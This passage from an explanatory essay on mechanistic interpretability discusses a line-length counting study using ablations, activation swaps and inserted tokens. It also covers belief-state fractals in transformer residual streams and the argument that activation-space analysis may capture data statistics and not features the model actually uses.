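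The curve alone is limited evidence. Averaging removes everything that doesn't vary with the count, and neighbouring counts occur in similar places in a line, so we would expect some kind of smooth curve whether or not the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested its effect on the output:

- They removed the subspace of the leading components from the activations at an early layer. This greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a newline, unlike removing a random subspace of the same size.
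- They swapped the average for one count with the average for another. Their prompt had 42 characters in its last line, a width of about 50, and a next word, "aluminum", that was too long to fit. Changing the apparent count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six-dimensional part.

The swap is the stronger test because Gurnee and colleagues changed the count to a particular value and predicted the result. They made the swap at three adjacent layers and on the last two tokens, setting the count at the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two consistent. The removal could also have damaged other information in the same subspace. They say researchers can't generally assume a subspace found by PCA holds only one kind of information.

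Gurnee and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing only the text. Some of the attention heads involved in counting attend from one newline to the previous one. In listings of changes to computer code, the same heads attend back to the string "@@", which marks where a section starts. The researchers inserted "@@" into the prose prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model became much less likely to predict the newline.

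They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most moderately changed the probability of a newline, which was 0.79 in the original prompt, but a newline remained the most likely token. A few badly disrupted the prediction, mostly pairs related to code or used as separators. The more a pair diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to change the newline's probability. This is good evidence for the role of those heads, because inserting text doesn't require choosing a direction or layer.

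An intervention can change the output as predicted and still mislead researchers about the mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing a subspace can have the intended effect by activating a normally dormant pathway. It helps to check that the suspected component varies with the property in ordinary texts, and that adding it has an effect and removing it impairs the behavior.

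### A shape predicted beforehand

All the work above starts from a pattern that someone noticed. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, instead predicted the pattern before looking for it. They trained transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step.

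Someone who knows the rules of the process but sees only the tokens can work out how probable each hidden state is. With three hidden states, these three probabilities add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point. For the process in the paper's main example, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

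Shai and colleagues expected a transformer that predicts the tokens well to keep track of this belief. They recorded the residual stream at every position and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in it. If $x_i$ is an activation and $b_i$ is the belief after the same tokens, the regression finds the matrix $W$ and constant vector $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \|W x_i + c - b_i\|^2.$$

The projected activations closely matched the predicted fractal. A blurred triangle would have counted against the hypothesis. A t-SNE map couldn't have provided this test because it has no fixed axes to compare with a prediction.

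One reader objected that the fractal might be an artefact of how the beliefs are drawn. If the method converted activations into probabilities and then displayed those in a way that makes smooth sets look fractal, the pattern would be weak evidence about the transformer. The reply was that a single linear projection takes the residual stream directly to the plane where the fractal appears, with no intermediate conversion to probabilities. The reader had said this would change their mind.

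The reply answers the objection about drawing, but fractals can also come from a simple memory of recent tokens. If each of three tokens is assigned a corner of a triangle, and a point moves halfway to the latest token's corner at every step, the points it visits form a fractal, although the rule only keeps a fading record of recent tokens. The evidence therefore depends on how closely the activations match the particular fractal that the process predicts. The comparison should use sequences that the regression hasn't seen and include the same regression on the recent tokens alone and on an untrained transformer's activations. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model uses the beliefs. Testing that would require moving an activation to the position of a different belief and checking whether the next-token probabilities change accordingly.

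### Structure in the data or in the model's computation

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that any analysis of activations alone is likely to find "features of the activations", which describe the statistics of the vectors, rather than the features that the model's computations use. Activations can preserve structure from the text even if no later layer depends on it.

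In an example from the discussion of the post, data points lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer only rotates the plane. A method for finding structure will still describe the curve in detail after the rotation, but the layer would have rotated any other arrangement of points in the same way. Similarly, a cluster on a t-SNE map can arise from differences in vocabulary.

As a second example, suppose the inputs describe red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and the plot shows four clusters. The model might represent colour and shape separately, or it might have one feature for each combination. The activations could be the same either way. Swapping the colour part wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because a red circle would become an ordinary blue circle under both. The researcher would have to find out what later layers respond to, for instance by removing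 the shape part and checking whether they still respond to colour.

Neighbour shares, silhouette scores and clustering can't resolve the objection, because they describe the same activations more precisely. Probes have the same limitation. Repeating the result across models doesn't help either if the models were trained on similar text. Comparisons with word counts or an untrained model address part of the objection, since they show which groups would appear without any learning.

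Interventions test most directly whether a model uses a property found in its activations. A probe might find the number of characters in a line even if the model never used it, because the count is a property of the text. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, the model broke lines according to the new count, which shows that it used this information.

Gradients take less computation than interventions. If $g$ is the gradient of some output with respect to the activation, a small change $\delta$ in the activation changes the output by about $g \cdot \delta$. Suppose two groups of texts differ by 20 units along a punctuation direction, where the gradient is 0.01, and by 2 units along a sentiment direction, where it is 1. Punctuation would dominate the plot but change the output by only 0.2, while sentiment would change it by 2. This estimate is rough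 for large differences, so it is best used to choose which interventions to try.

In replies to comments, Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that interventions give some evidence about whether a feature affects the output, but consider this "not ambitious enough". A direction close to the one the model uses would have nearly the same effect, and researchers seldom know exactly what the output should be after a change. They favour methods that find features using information from several layers or from gradients, though they say that simple versions of some of these have similar problems. They also agree with a commenter that their argument "is not a knockdown argument" against starting with activations. A t-SNE plot only has to suggest what to test, so researchers can still use one despite this objection, but they should intervene before claiming that the model uses a property.
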